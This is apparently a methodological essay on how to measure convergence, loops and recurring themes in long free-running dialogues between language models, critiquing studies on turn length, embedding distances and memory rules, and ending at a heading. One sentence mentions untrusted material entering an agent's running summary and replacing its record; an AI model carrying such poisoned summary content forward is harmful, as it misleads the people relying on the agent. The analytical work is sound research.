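Kong and colleagues trained Qwen-7B during its conversations, rewarding messages that differed from the previous two rounds, from the opening rounds and from what the other copies were writing. This was the only change they tried that significantly increased the distance between runs, by 0.26. But the runs were far apart because each had broken down into different nonsense. One repeated "next" and the Chinese for "step" in various combinations, and another produced fragments around the word "mathematical". The team recognized this and did not count the result as a success.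 The runs also overlapped somewhat, since the Chinese phrase for "next step" appears in all three printed samples.

These opposite results probably depend on which tokens the runs used. The runs at temperature 2.0 shared one huge vocabulary, while each trained run reused a different small set of tokens. The distance between runs was not evidence about their themes in either case.

The starting point of a measurement can mislead in a similar way. The training increased diversity within runs by 0.40 when measured from the first ten rounds, but only by a statistically insignificant 0.09 when measured from rounds 11 to 20. The runs had jumped away from their openings early and then mostly stayed where they were. Any loop that begins after the first block will look like this, because its distance from the opening stays large while it repeats. Comparing neighboring blocks would reveal the loop,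 because the distance between them would be close to zero.

Kong and colleagues checked their embedding distances against the text. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rated how similar in meaning 200 pairs of ten-round blocks were, without seeing the distances. Ratings tended to fall as distance increased, with correlations of −0.86 and −0.72. This is good support for the measure on ordinary conversations, but all the pairs came from runs at the default settings, so the check doesn't cover garbled text. The pairs also mixed five models, and distinguishing a Phi-4 conversation from a Claude one may be easier than ranking two Phi-4 conversations.

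An experimenter can test a distance measure on texts for which the correct result is already known. Shuffling the words of two unrelated transcripts shows how much distance it assigns between two pieces of nonsense, and copying a single message fifty times shows how it scores a pure loop. If the shuffled transcripts score as more alike than two real conversations on one subject, a low distance is evidence of a shared theme only if a reader has first confirmed that the text makes sense.

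### A worked example

Suppose two copies of an open model talk for 60 turns at temperature 0.7. There are 20 runs, four from each of five seed prompts, and no prompt mentions the sea. A coder reads the last ten turns of each run and labels 15 of the 20 runs as about lighthouses. These numbers are invented.

The experimenter first measures compression and entropy. In nine of the lighthouse runs, the compression ratio is about 3 and the entropy is close to what it was at turn 10. In the other six, the ratio is above 20 and the entropy is below 0.1 bits, so these runs are looping. Two of the five runs on other subjects are also looping.

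Next, a second coder classifies the eight looping runs again, using the turns before each loop and one copy of the repeated passage. Four of the six lighthouse loops came from conversations about lighthouses. The other two came from conversations about maps and insomnia, and were labeled as lighthouse runs because they repeated the line "The light is still on." This reduces the number of lighthouse runs from 15 to 13.

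The experimenter then makes 20 new runs at temperature 1.0 from the same seeds, and the coders apply the same procedure. They find the text readable at both temperatures.

| | 0.7, first coding | 0.7, after recoding | 1.0, after recoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouses, varied wording | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Lighthouses, in a loop | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Other subject, varied wording | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Other subject, in a loop | 2 | 4 | 1 |

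At the higher temperature, the number of runs that loop falls from eight of 20 to one of 20, a difference that chance would produce only about 2 percent of the time. Lighthouses appear in 13 runs at the lower temperature and 12 at the higher. With only 20 runs at each temperature, the true difference for lighthouses could be as large as 30 percentage points in either direction, so the experimenter can say that the theme persists at the higher temperature but not that temperature has no effect on it.

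An average embedding distance would have hidden the theme. Suppose every pair of runs at temperature 0.7 is 0.38 apart at turn 10. By turn 60, the 13 lighthouse runs are only 0.20 from each other, but all the remaining pairs are 0.50 apart, partly because of the loops on other subjects. The average over all 190 pairs is still 0.38.

The experimenter then returns to turn 50 of the nine lighthouse runs with varied wording and generates 20 ten-turn continuations from each. Of these 180 continuations, 162 end on lighthouses, almost all in different words. When the eight looping runs are continued from turn 50, 152 of 160 continuations repeat the same passage at temperature 0.7, and 96 of 160 do at 1.0. A temperature of 1.0 almost prevents loops from forming but is much less effective at ending them.

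Lighthouses are a real recurring theme for this model. They appear in at least two of the four runs from every seed prompt, they remain after repeated passages are removed, and the dialogues keep discussing them in new words. The loops are a separate problem that depends on the temperature, and they inflated the original count by two. Whether lighthouses are an attractor is less certain. If 10 percent of the continuations leave the subject within ten turns, the chance of leaving is about 1 percent per turn, and the average stay would be about 95 turns, longer than any of the runs.

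## What appears after 10, 30 and 1,000 turns

Published dialogues between models range from 10 turns to about 7,000. By turn 20, different models have usually gone in different directions. By turn 30, many dialogues between copies of a model have turned into goodbyes or repetition, while others are still developing a subject. In the longest runs, the meaning of the text changes little after an opening that is longer than most other experiments.

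### Turns, rounds and tokens

Turns can differ greatly in length. If the copies in a 30-turn dialogue write 200-word messages for 20 turns and single emojis for the last ten, the emojis make up a third of the turns but only about 20 tokens, less than half a percent of the text.

A round can contain several turns. A 1,000-round run by Kong and colleagues has about seven messages per round and at most 200 tokens per message, which makes about 7,000 turns and up to 1.4 million tokens. It reaches its thousandth turn at around round 143. Each ten-round block they measured contains about 70 messages, more than twice as many as a 30-turn dialogue. In a 30-turn dialogue, each copy speaks 15 times if there are two copies and 10 times if there are three.

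Whether turns or tokens give the fairer comparison depends on why a dialogue converges. A loop that comes from copying repeated phrases should depend mainly on the amount of text. Models that thank each other do so about once per message, regardless of its length, so convergence on gratitude should depend more on the number of turns. An experimenter could test this by comparing 40 messages of 50 tokens with 10 messages of 200 tokens, which add up to the same amount of text. If the models start thanking each other at turn 8 in both cases, the number of turns matters more than the amount of text.

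### Ten and twenty turns

Ko and Geiping's debates lasted 20 turns. Each began with a neutral statement about a controversial topic. The researchers instructed one copy of a model to support a position and the other to oppose it, and gave both reasons for their side. To compare debates on different topics, they subtracted the average embedding for each topic from the embedding of every message on that topic. The result reflected how a model argued more than what the debate was about.

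The debates of all the models started in roughly the same region, but over the 20 turns each model moved toward a region of its own. The models were much more alike after two or three turns than they were later.

Ko and Geiping also tried to measure how separate the final regions are, using this score for each model A:

$$S(A) = \frac{\min_{B \ne A} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

W(A) is the average squared distance of A's final messages from their own center, and d²(A,B) is the average squared distance between a final message by A and one by B. All eight models scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. The researchers concluded that each model's region is separate from its nearest neighbor's.

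The scores don't support that conclusion, because this formula can't give a value below 1. The average squared distance between two groups equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centers. Suppose two models both have final messages at −1 and 1, so their regions are identical and each has a spread of 1. The four possible pairings have squared distances of 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2, so both models score 2. Seven of the eight reported scores lie between 1.50 and 2.39, which is compatible with considerable overlap. Gemini Flash is the exception. Without any separation, it could reach its score of 4.08 only if its neighbor's spread were about three times its own.

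The plotted paths are better evidence because they show the models starting together and moving apart. The repeats with different random seeds also help, but they covered only selected debates, so they don't show that every model has a stable end region.

Claude 4.5 Opus ran for only 10 turns in the comparison because longer runs were too expensive. Its "end region" is where it was at turn 10, while the other models' regions come from turn 20. If the models were still moving apart between those turns, Opus may not have reached the region where it would have ended up. Comparing every model at turn 10 would be fairer.

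When two different models debated, each tended to end up closer to the region its partner reached when debating itself. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. In a dialogue between two copies of the same model, both sides push in the same direction, which may help explain why each model reaches a recognizable region within 20 turns. This doesn't show whether the model would stay there for another 20 turns.

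### Thirty turns

The MATS survey used the same 30-turn limit for many models, which was far too long or too short for some of them. It included several checkpoints of OLMo, which are versions saved at different stages of training. With some early checkpoints, the copies entered a two-message loop of empty phrases, such as thanking each other for a kind offer of help, between turn 2 and turn 11, and the remaining 20 or so turns contain no new information.

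The loops were worst during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. At step 6,000 of that stage, all the runs ended in exact repetition. After the next stage, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, the same seed prompts led to programming tutorials and a serialized fantasy story. Early in the final stage, reinforcement learning, the copies discussed physics and gene editing. By step 2,300, four of the five runs had shrunk to short meditative lines about being present and waiting.

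Other OLMo runs were still developing when they reached the turn limit. In one, the copies were discussing the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilizations. With only five runs per checkpoint, small differences between checkpoints may be due to chance. But some runs were looping by turn 2 while others were still developing at turn 30, a difference large enough that no single turn limit suits both.

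A GPT-5.2 dialogue in the survey shows how a late change can reverse a conclusion. Left to itself, this model designs systems such as checklists, decision procedures and numbered versions of plans. In this dialogue, two copies were told to have a natural conversation, under nine prohibitions covering frameworks, version numbers, code and similar habits. They began by discussing why busy days can feel alike, and an experimenter who stopped at turn 10 would have reported that the prohibitions worked. By turn 22, the copies had built a branching procedure in which one side picks two words and receives a ten-minute task in return.

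The prohibitions held up better when the seed prompt also supplied a topic. In three runs about climbing, the copies stayed on the subject for all 30 turns. Their late messages still returned to the model's usual style, analyzing falls as chains of cause and effect, much as the model normally analyzes a system.

Anthropic repeated its self-interaction experiment on a range of Claude models for the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns, beginning with variations on "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Conversations in the Claude Opus 4 experiment also had 30 turns, but the newer models usually talked about other things and ended their conversations differently.

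| Model | Most common subject | A common end state |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Ecstatic affirmations and cosmic symbols (32% of conversations) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | Exchanges of single emojis (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to conclude (55%) |

Consciousness was the main subject in 72 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5 percent of those by Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. The ecstatic ending disappeared with the 4.5 generation. The models differed widely at the same run length, so not every Claude model reaches Claude Opus 4's bliss state after 30 turns.

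The card reports subjects and endings separately. Half of the Mythos Preview conversations centered on uncertainty and 55 percent ended in circular talk, but anywhere from 5 to 50 percent of all conversations could have done both. The card therefore doesn't show whether discussing uncertainty tends to make it hard for the copies to conclude, or whether they have that trouble whatever they discuss.

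Anthropic also reports that in some conversations, the copies start a small project, soon drop it, and then either signal that they want to stop or drift into loops. In one Mythos Preview conversation, they discussed whether their uncertainty was genuine, wrote a sonnet about it, and then spent the late turns exchanging handshake emojis and farewells. The transcript would probably have looked like a philosophical discussion if it had ended after 10 turns, and like a collaboration on a poem if it had ended midway.

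Several of the later cards have no section on this experiment. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists interviews, task preferences and expressed emotion among its welfare tests, but has no heading for self-interactions. The July card for Claude Opus 5 and the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also lack one. Readers can't infer from the April results how these newer models would behave, because the endings changed so much from one generation to the next.

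### A hundred greetings

Anthropic's April card also includes a longer test in which a user repeatedly sends Claude Mythos Preview the word "hi". The user contributes almost nothing, so nearly everything new in the conversation comes from the model's own earlier messages, although it isn't a free-running dialogue because the greetings come from outside.

For roughly the first seven turns, the model responds with confusion and comments on the pattern. It then starts something playful, such as a story or a newsletter, and makes it more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns. In one conversation, eleven animals from a land called Hi-topia set out to confront a villain named Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter. Eventually the replies shrink to one or two emojis, or to "hi".

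A 10-turn run would end just after the model's confusion, and a 30-turn run would end while the story was still growing. Only a run of perhaps 100 turns would show the story ending and the replies then shrinking, much as they do in many free-running dialogues. If Anthropic counts a greeting and its answer as one turn, as the numbering in the stories suggests, 100 turns are 200 messages.

The model often placed the climax of a story at a round-numbered turn. One conversation had a haiku planned for turn 15, a screenplay for turn 20 and a grand ceremony for turn 50. So a model can respond to the length of a conversation even when nobody has told it the limit. In a free-running dialogue, it could write a celebration at turn 50 just because of the turn number, and an experimenter who inspects only turns 50 and 100 might mistake that for a typical message.

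### A thousand rounds

Kong and colleagues ran each of five models (Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4-mini and the more recent Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra) three times for 1,000 rounds. After thousands of messages, the text was still fairly close in meaning to where it began. On average, the last 500 rounds lay at a cosine distance of 0.192 from the first ten (95 percent confidence interval 0.165 to 0.220), an angle of 36 degrees.

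This doesn't necessarily contradict the 30-turn experiments, in which Claude Opus 4 went from philosophy to near silence, because the starting point here is an average over the first ten rounds, or about 70 turns. If a dialogue goes through all its phases in 30 turns and then stops changing, more than half of that average already comes from the end state, so the distance measured later will be small. The 1,000-round result is good evidence that little changes after the first 70 turns or so, but it barely measures how much changes before then.

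A run can keep moving while staying at a steady distance from its start, as a person does when walking in a circle around a tree. Other measures suggest a slow narrowing. Kong and colleagues divided the Vendi score by the number of messages, and the result fell by 0.020 between the early and late parts of the runs. For a sample of 100 messages, that is equivalent to losing two distinct ones. The decline is small but statistically significant, and it appears even when the samples contain the same number of tokens.

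Meanwhile, the total number of different words kept growing. In a related analysis over 200 rounds, almost all of the most common words from early in a run stayed in use, while the rarest dropped out quickly. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because a word that appeared once in the opening is unlikely to appear in any particular later block. The growing total shows that other rare words replaced the old ones, but they didn't take the conversation to new subjects.

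The team compared the model conversations with Reddit threads on the same topics and of the same length in tokens. The human threads moved 0.140 further from their starting points and were more varied. The comparison is not quite even, because a Reddit thread can draw on many people with different experiences and access to the news, whereas each model conversation had three copies of one model. Three friends talking without access to outside information would be a closer match.

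Kong and colleagues also tested whether the first 50 rounds of a run predict where it will level off. They fitted a curve to those rounds, assuming that the distance from the start rises quickly and then slows as it approaches a limit. The predicted limits were off by an average of 0.060.

That is close enough to get the general level right, since the distances are around 0.19, but it is less useful for telling runs apart. The 15 runs had a standard deviation of 0.056, so if their distances follow a bell curve, guessing the overall average for every run would be off by only about 0.045 on average. The early rounds may therefore be enough to predict that a run will level off at a low value, but there is little sign that they can be used to predict which runs will end up further away.

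Such a forecast works better when a run settles quickly. A run that is heading for a distance of 0.20 and covers half of the remaining gap every 20 rounds reaches 0.165 after 50 rounds, and the bend in its curve is easy to see. If it covers half of the remaining gap every 200 rounds instead, it reaches only 0.03 after 50 rounds, and the curve still looks almost straight, so the data fit many different limits. Those 50 rounds are about 350 turns, more than ten times the length of a typical free-running dialogue, so 30 turns are too few to expect a similar forecast.

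The 200-round runs suggest that runs of the same model do not all settle in the same place. At the default temperature, runs of GPT-4-mini were on average more than twice as far from each other as from their own openings, and the same was true of Phi-4. If all the runs of a model had moved to one point, the distances between them would have fallen to nearly zero. Each run seems instead to have stayed fairly close to where it started, so the opening messages may have a lasting effect. This pattern fits an attractor that is a broad region much better than one that is a single theme.

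Different models stayed distinguishable too. Between the first and last 30 rounds, all four models the team compared moved from making statements toward asking questions. Three became warmer in tone, while GPT-5.6 Luna became more detached. A program trained to recognize which model had written a text still did well late in the conversations. Ko and Geiping found that each model develops differently over 20 turns of debate, and these runs, many times as long, show a similar pattern.

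When a single copy of a model continued its own text with no partner, its distance from the start rose early and then slowed, as it did in the dialogues. Inserting random outside material every 30 rounds didn't reliably make the runs range further. If the dialogues had slowed only because they lacked new input, these insertions might have sent them in a new direction. However, the test had only three runs per model, so it could have missed a modest effect.

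In runs this long, each copy saw only the recent messages and some older ones that the software retrieved because they seemed relevant. This kind of retrieval tends to bring back earlier messages on the current subject, which may have helped keep the runs near their starting points.

### Dialogues that cannot end

The goodbye loops and silences at turn 30 may reflect the inability to end the conversation more than anything about the model. In most of these experiments, a copy of a model has to produce another message even after it has said goodbye. Two people who had to keep talking after their conversation was over would probably repeat themselves too.

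The transcripts strongly support this objection. When Claude Opus 4 could end its conversations, it did so after about 7 turns, usually before reaching the emojis. In the longer conversation about uncertainty and the sonnet, one copy of Mythos Preview promised to let the next symbol be the last word. The other thanked it and agreed that this was the last word, but another message followed, consisting of a turtle. For one model in the MATS survey, farewells took up 9 to 15 of the 30 turns. A copy of Claude told to play a human user described closing its laptop after a long series of goodbyes.

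A model in such a setup has to produce a message every turn, so it can only represent silence in text. In an informal test that Anthropic describes, a user kept sending "hi" to Claude Sonnet 3.5. The model warned that it would stop responding, and then answered "[No response]." In a free-running dialogue, the script would pass that text to the other copy as a new message to answer.

This also explains why the endings are so repetitive. The most natural reply to a goodbye is another goodbye, so once both copies have said it, each new goodbye prompts another. The exchange can continue indefinitely even if neither copy prefers farewells.

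However, a missing exit can't explain everything that happens in long runs. The OLMo copies were locked in a loop by turn 2, before they had exhausted a conversation. GPT-5.2 returned to designing systems, which doesn't look like an attempt to leave. The subjects that Claude models choose, such as consciousness or uncertainty, appear in the opening messages, long before any goodbyes. Kong and colleagues saw the same leveling off in a single copy that continued its own text and had no partner to say goodbye to. The objection is strong for farewells, emojis and blank messages, but weak for themes that appear earlier.

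One reply is that AI agents at work can also have no way to end a conversation. Two companies might each set up an agent that answers every email it receives. If one agent thanks the other for confirming a delivery, the other may thank it in return, and they could continue until a person notices or the budget runs out. It doesn't matter to the companies that the conversation had reached a natural end after the third email, because the agents keep sending messages.

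The missing exit isn't limited to experiments, since Claude Mythos Preview also couldn't leave some of its interactions with users. When Anthropic interviewed the model, it said it would prefer to be able to end conversations, and it most often suggested a tool for doing so wherever it is deployed. Its main reasons were that consent matters and that a small share of conversations are harmful. The interviews don't show that it would use the tool just because a conversation had nothing left to cover.

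Still, an agent at work usually has a task and keeps getting messages from customers or colleagues, so the email example is plausible mainly for agents that deal only with each other after the task is done. The turns that models are forced to take in a 30-turn dialogue represent that situation fairly well, but they are a poor guide to what a model would do if it could stop.

An experimenter can study both in the same run by letting each copy mark where it would end the conversation, then continuing anyway. If the first mark comes at turn 12, turns 1 to 12 show what the copies discuss before either would stop, and turns 13 to 30 show what they do when made to continue. However, a copy that receives another message after marking an end may start writing about being ignored. To check whether offering the option changes the later turns, some runs should omit it.

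## What the models still see: truncated, summarized and retrieved history

Once a dialogue outgrows the context window, the script running it has to leave something out, and many scripts start doing so earlier to save money. The few experiments on this suggest that memory affects how far apart separate runs end up, but none of the memory changes they tested reliably made dialogues more varied.

### Five history rules

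With full history, the script adds each new message to the transcript and sends the whole transcript every time. The seed prompt and any persona described in the system prompt make up less and less of the input, and the models' own messages soon make up most of it. Repeated phrases also accumulate, which encourages copying.

A sliding window keeps only the most recent text. Suppose it holds 8,000 tokens, including the reply the model is about to write. The seed prompt is one short sentence, and each turn is 300 tokens long. Before turn 27, the 26 earlier turns take up 7,800 tokens, so another reply would exceed the limit. A script that deletes whole messages, oldest first, then removes the seed and turn 1. From then on, each copy reads the last 25 turns.

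After that, the seed affects the dialogue only through the messages it influenced. Copy A writes the last message with the seed in view at turn 25, and that message drops out before turn 51. Any influence the seed still has by then comes through messages written without the seed in view. A 30-turn run ends just after the seed disappears, so it can't show which themes would persist without it.

A window also changes how much of the text the copies read is repetition. Suppose 20 varied turns come before 20 nearly identical farewells. With full history, farewells make up half of the transcript. With a 25-turn window they make up 80 percent, and after five more farewells they fill the window. But the window never holds more than 25 farewells, while a full transcript could eventually hold hundreds. Whether a window makes a loop harder to leave depends on whether the share of repeated text matters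 more than the number of repetitions. A shorter window also reduces K in Zekri and colleagues' convergence bound, but that bound is too loose to settle the question.

With a running summary, the script might keep the last ten turns word for word and, every ten turns, have the model merge the ten turns before those into the existing summary. A detail from turn 3 then has to survive every rewrite. If it has an 80 percent chance of surviving each one, it has a 33 percent chance of lasting through five rewrites and an 11 percent chance of lasting through ten. A theme that comes up in every turn is added again at each rewrite, so it is more likely to stay in the summary than a detail mentioned once.

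For retrieval, the script stores every past message with its embedding. Before each turn, it finds the stored messages closest in meaning to the current one and adds them to the recent text. This reinforces the current subject with earlier messages about it. If the copies are discussing harbors, and the store holds ten messages about harbors and fifty about other things, the five messages the script retrieves will probably all be about harbors. The copies won't read the other fifty unless the conversation comes near their subjects again.

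The most drastic rule is replacement, where each model receives only the latest message, without even its own previous turn. Repetition can't build up from turn to turn, and a subject continues only if every message carries it forward. The two-state model with fixed chances of entering and leaving a theme suits this rule best, because the latest message alone doesn't show how long the dialogue has been on its theme.

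### Does a longer memory preserve a change?

Inserting text into a loop and checking whether its effect lasts can show what a history rule preserves. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, did this with GPT-4o-mini, which continued its own text for 30 steps at a temperature of 0.8. At step 15, the script replaced the model's output with a passage from a different loop. One version of the loop kept only the last 12,000 characters (about 3,000 tokens), and another kept the full history.

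Kaplanski embedded the last 4,000 characters at each step and sorted the embeddings into 12 clusters of similar text. He counted a loop as having escaped if it jumped to a new cluster right after the insertion and ended outside its original cluster.

With the 12,000-character window, about 36 percent of loops escaped after a 400-token insertion, the largest Kaplanski tried with that window. With full history, 53 percent escaped after an insertion of the same size, and 74 to 79 percent escaped after insertions of 1,500 to 3,000 tokens. The 36 percent figure should be compared with the 53 percent figure, since the higher ones come from much larger insertions.

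Kaplanski attributes this to the window dropping the passage that caused the change before the run ends. If each step adds 1,000 characters, a 12,000-character window loses a passage from step 15 at around step 27. The model then continues from text without the passage and may go back to what it would have written anyway. An experimenter who looked only at step 29 might conclude that the passage never had an effect.

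This can happen, but it's unclear whether it happened here. The paper mostly gives the length of the model's outputs as about 600 characters. At that length, the passage would stay in the window until about step 35, after the run had ended. Elsewhere the paper gives about 1,000 characters, which would fit the explanation. Kaplanski has published the loops, so someone could check.

A breakdown of the 400-token results raises a more serious doubt. The full-history counts below are calculated from rounded percentages.

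| | Last 12,000 characters | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| Loops tested | 200 | 200 |
| Jumped right after the insertion | 69 | about 136 |
| Jumped and ended outside the original cluster | 56 | about 106 |
| Share of jumps that lasted | 81% | 78% |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the immediate jumps, when the passage had just arrived and both versions still contained it. Among the loops that jumped, a longer memory did not change how many stayed away. The 56 loops are also 28 percent of 200, not the reported 36 percent.

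The clustering method may explain the gap. When Kaplanski applied a different method to the short-window loops, the share of loops that jumped rose from 34.5 to 68.5 percent, almost exactly the full-history figure. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that forgetting made these loops return. Sorting both sets of loops into the same clusters would be a better test.

When the model read the full history, the share of loops that escaped rose from 31 percent with a 200-token insertion to 53 percent with 400 tokens and 79 percent with 1,500. By step 15 the loop had produced about 10,000 characters, so these insertions made up roughly 7, 14 and 38 percent of the text the model then read. Most settled loops escaped only when the inserted passage made up a substantial part of the history.

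When one passage was repeated to reach the same length, 54 to 58 percent of loops escaped, compared with 74 to 79 percent when different passages were joined. Kaplanski suggests that the model recovers more easily from a single repeated signal. This is a little surprising, given how strongly repetition makes models copy, though there were only 50 loops at each size.

### Text that the model sees only once

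Kaplanski also showed the model a passage for a single step and then removed it, leaving only what the model wrote after reading it. The table compares this with leaving the passage in. It shows the percentage of loops that ended in a different cluster from a matching loop without the passage, for inserted passages of 80 and 200 tokens.

| Instruction | What happens to the old text | Passage left in | Passage shown once |
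|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | Stays | 54–70% | 36–40% |
| Paraphrase the text | New output replaces it | 92–98% | 18–32% |
| Summarize and negate the text | New output replaces it | 90–92% | 12–18% |

The figures above 90 percent arise because, under replacement, a passage that stays in becomes the loop's entire history, so the model starts again from a new text. Kaplanski points out that this reveals little about how strongly the model tends to stay on a theme.

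A passage shown once had much less effect. The 36 to 40 percent for the continuation loop is barely above the 35 percent of cases in which two undisturbed loops ended in different clusters through random sampling alone. The figures for the other two loops were lower, perhaps because replacement removes a brief influence faster. Their different instructions could also explain this, since a model told to paraphrase has less freedom to follow up a new idea than one told to continue.

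Kong and colleagues inserted random outside passages every 30 rounds, with no reliable effect. These passages were also temporary, because the script added them to the prompt but never saved them in the copies' memory. New material might still widen a dialogue if it stayed in the history, as Kaplanski's larger insertions suggest.

### Removing and rearranging long-term memory

In the free-running dialogues of Kong and colleagues, each copy saw the recent rounds and material retrieved by relevance from its own store. In one test, the team removed the stores but still showed the copies the recent rounds. This test used only GPT-4-mini, in three runs of 200 rounds.

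The vocabulary grew, but the runs became more alike. The average distance between them fell from about 0.28 to 0.10, and each run stayed closer to its own opening. One explanation is that the store preserves details specific to each run, such as an event the copies invented in round 12. Without the store, each copy depends on recent text and on the model's general tendencies, which are the same in every run.

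The second test kept the store but changed which memories the software chose, in all four models that the team used for most of its comparisons. The new method reserved 45 percent of the space for memories from the last four rounds, 30 percent for those from 5 to 15 rounds back, and the rest for older ones. It discarded near-duplicates, and a memory that it had used in two consecutive rounds had to sit out the next two. It then grouped the candidates by topic, took one from each group, and filled the remaining space with the memories that scored highest on this formula:

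$$D_i = w_{\text{div}}\left(1 - \max_{j \in S}\cos(e_i, e_j)\right) + w_{\text{rel}}\,\text{rel}_i + w_{\text{rec}}\,r_i - w_{\text{used}}\log(1 + u_i)$$

S is the set of memories already chosen, so the first term rewards a memory for differing from all of them. The next two terms reward relevance and recency, and each w is a weight. The last term penalizes previous use, where $u_i$ is the number of times the software has already chosen the memory. The penalty is three times as large after seven uses as after one, because log 8 is three times log 2.

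None of this significantly changed how far the runs moved from their openings. Distances between runs fell in all four models, significantly in GPT-4-mini (by 0.19) and GPT-5.6 Luna (by 0.12). The change was in the same direction in the test without a store and may have a similar cause. Retrieval by relevance keeps bringing a run back to its own subject, which keeps it apart from other runs. Retrieval for variety weakens this effect, but it draws only on the run's own past, so it can't introduce a subject the copies have never mentioned.

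In another test, the history stayed the same but the prompt instructed the copies to treat it as "a blacklist, not a seed". Each message had to differ from what they remembered in at least three respects, such as topic, setting, characters or format. The runs moved further from their openings in all four models, by 0.02 to 0.09, but none of the increases was statistically significant. The largest increase, in GPT-4-mini, would matter if it were real, because the usual distance there is only about 0.12, but three runs per model are too few to tell. Even if the instruction helped each conversation range more widely, it didn't increase the distance between separate runs.

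Kong and colleagues ran single copies with the same kind of memory, and how far these runs moved from their openings did not differ significantly from the three-copy dialogues. With one copy instead of three, separate runs were much more alike for Phi-4 (by 0.28) and somewhat more alike for Luna (by 0.12). DeepSeek-V3's runs were 0.22 further apart, although this wasn't significant after correction. A single copy writes one message per round, while three copies write about seven, so the test changes the amount of text in memory as well as the number of participants.

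### When each model sees only the previous text

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied the replacement rule in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. At each of the 50 steps in a chain, a model received the previous model's text and an instruction. The instruction was either to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it for a new text, or to continue it. The team used six models, all from 2024 or earlier, and 20 human-written starting texts, and ran five chains for each combination of model, instruction and text.

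The team scored every text for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. To look for attractors, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's score at the end of a chain from its score at the start:

$$x_{\text{end}} = I + s\,x_{\text{start}}$$

If s is 0, the starting score makes no difference to the prediction. The team defined an attractor's strength as 1 − s and its position as I/(1 − s), the score at which the line predicts no change. For example, if I is 0.4 and s is 0.2 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1, the attractor has a strength of 0.8 and sits at 0.5. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 should then end at 0.3, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.9 should end at 0.58. Another 50 steps would bring them closer to the attractor, to 0.46 and 0.52.

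Attraction was strongest when models continued the text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. Attraction also increased with freedom in further experiments that varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed. Of the four properties, toxicity had the strongest attractors, with scores falling quickly toward zero. In Llama 3 8B, a higher temperature strengthened attraction for the two more restrictive instructions but not for continuation. Perez and colleagues suggest that a higher temperature loosens the limits on what the model can write, which matters less when the instruction sets few limits.

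Strength here measures how completely a chain loses its starting score, not how closely the chains agree at the end. Suppose half the chains end at −0.9 and half at 0.9, regardless of where they began. The line is then flat, the strength is 1, and the attractor's position is 0, a score that no chain reaches. Something similar may have affected the results for the two Llama 3 models, whose positivity scores split into two groups.

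Kaplanski found a related pattern in a larger set of undisturbed loops, with 1,350 for each instruction. A program that predicted from step 10 which cluster a loop would end in was right about 90 percent of the time for paraphrasing and 80 percent for continuation. On loops that began with unfamiliar kinds of text, its accuracy fell to 60 percent for paraphrasing but only to 73 percent for continuation. The opening's topic apparently had a strong influence on where a paraphrasing loop ended. Although the model saw only the latest version, the instruction to preserve the meaning carried the topic from one version to the next.

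A free-running dialogue has an open-ended prompt, so it should behave more like continuation than rephrasing. If the telephone results carry over, the tone of the seed prompt should matter little by the end of the dialogue. Those results don't show that the subject would also converge, because Perez and colleagues didn't measure it and texts with the same tone can have different subjects.

### What a summary might do to a dialogue

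The evidence on summaries is indirect. None of the 13 kinds of change Kong and colleagues tried was a running summary. The closest case is Kaplanski's summarize-and-negate loop, which settled early. The program could predict the loop's final cluster from step 5 with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 77 percent for continuation. But that loop also reversed the text's meaning at every step, and it summarized a single output, whereas a running summary would cover a conversation.

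The way summaries work suggests that they would affect the two kinds of convergence differently. Twenty farewells of 300 tokens each fill 6,000 tokens with nearly identical phrases that a model can easily copy. A summary might reduce them to "The two have said goodbye many times." Without the repeated phrases, the models should find it easier to leave a verbatim loop, at least once the recent turns no longer contain it. But a model reading the summary can still tell that the conversation is about saying goodbye, so the theme may persist.

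A summary could also create a theme. If two of ten turns mention a lighthouse and the rest wander, a model asked for a one-sentence summary might write that the participants are discussing lighthouses. Both copies would then read that description before every later turn, without the other eight turns to counter it. Kaplanski describes a similar security risk in working agents, in which untrusted material gets into a summary that then replaces the original record.

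Loss of detail is easier to predict. In Mohamed and colleagues' translation chains, a story about a road accident kept its subject through 100 round trips, but almost every fact in it changed. A summary that a model rewrites every ten turns would probably lose details similarly, but faster, because it also has to get shorter.

An experimenter could test these predictions by continuing one 40-turn transcript many times under three conditions: the models receive the full transcript, only the last ten turns, or the last ten turns plus a summary of the rest. Any difference between the second and third conditions would come from the summary. If the dialogues keep to the old theme with the summary but not with the last ten turns alone, the summary is preserving the theme. If they also repeat themselves less with the summary than with the full transcript, the summary is leaving out some of the text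 that causes the repetition. The full transcript has to fit in the context window throughout the run, or the first condition becomes a sliding window partway through.

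## Choosing the run length and the number of runs

A run is long enough when continuing it wouldn't change the conclusion, and the only way to find out is to continue some runs. A workable procedure is to choose the outcome measure, make a few pilot runs several times longer than the planned length, and test whether the measure levels off before setting the final length. Extending a random subset of the main runs then checks whether that length was enough.

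### Choosing the measure first

A run can level off on one measure while it keeps changing on another. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts. In one GPT-4o run of 101 rewrites, the prompt stayed between 200 and 300 words for most of the run after about the tenth rewrite, but its content kept changing.

Before the main runs, the experimenter also has to choose the embedding model, the number of clusters, and how long a run must stay on a theme to count as converged. Someone who tries several options afterwards can often find one that gives the result they hoped for.

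### Testing for a plateau

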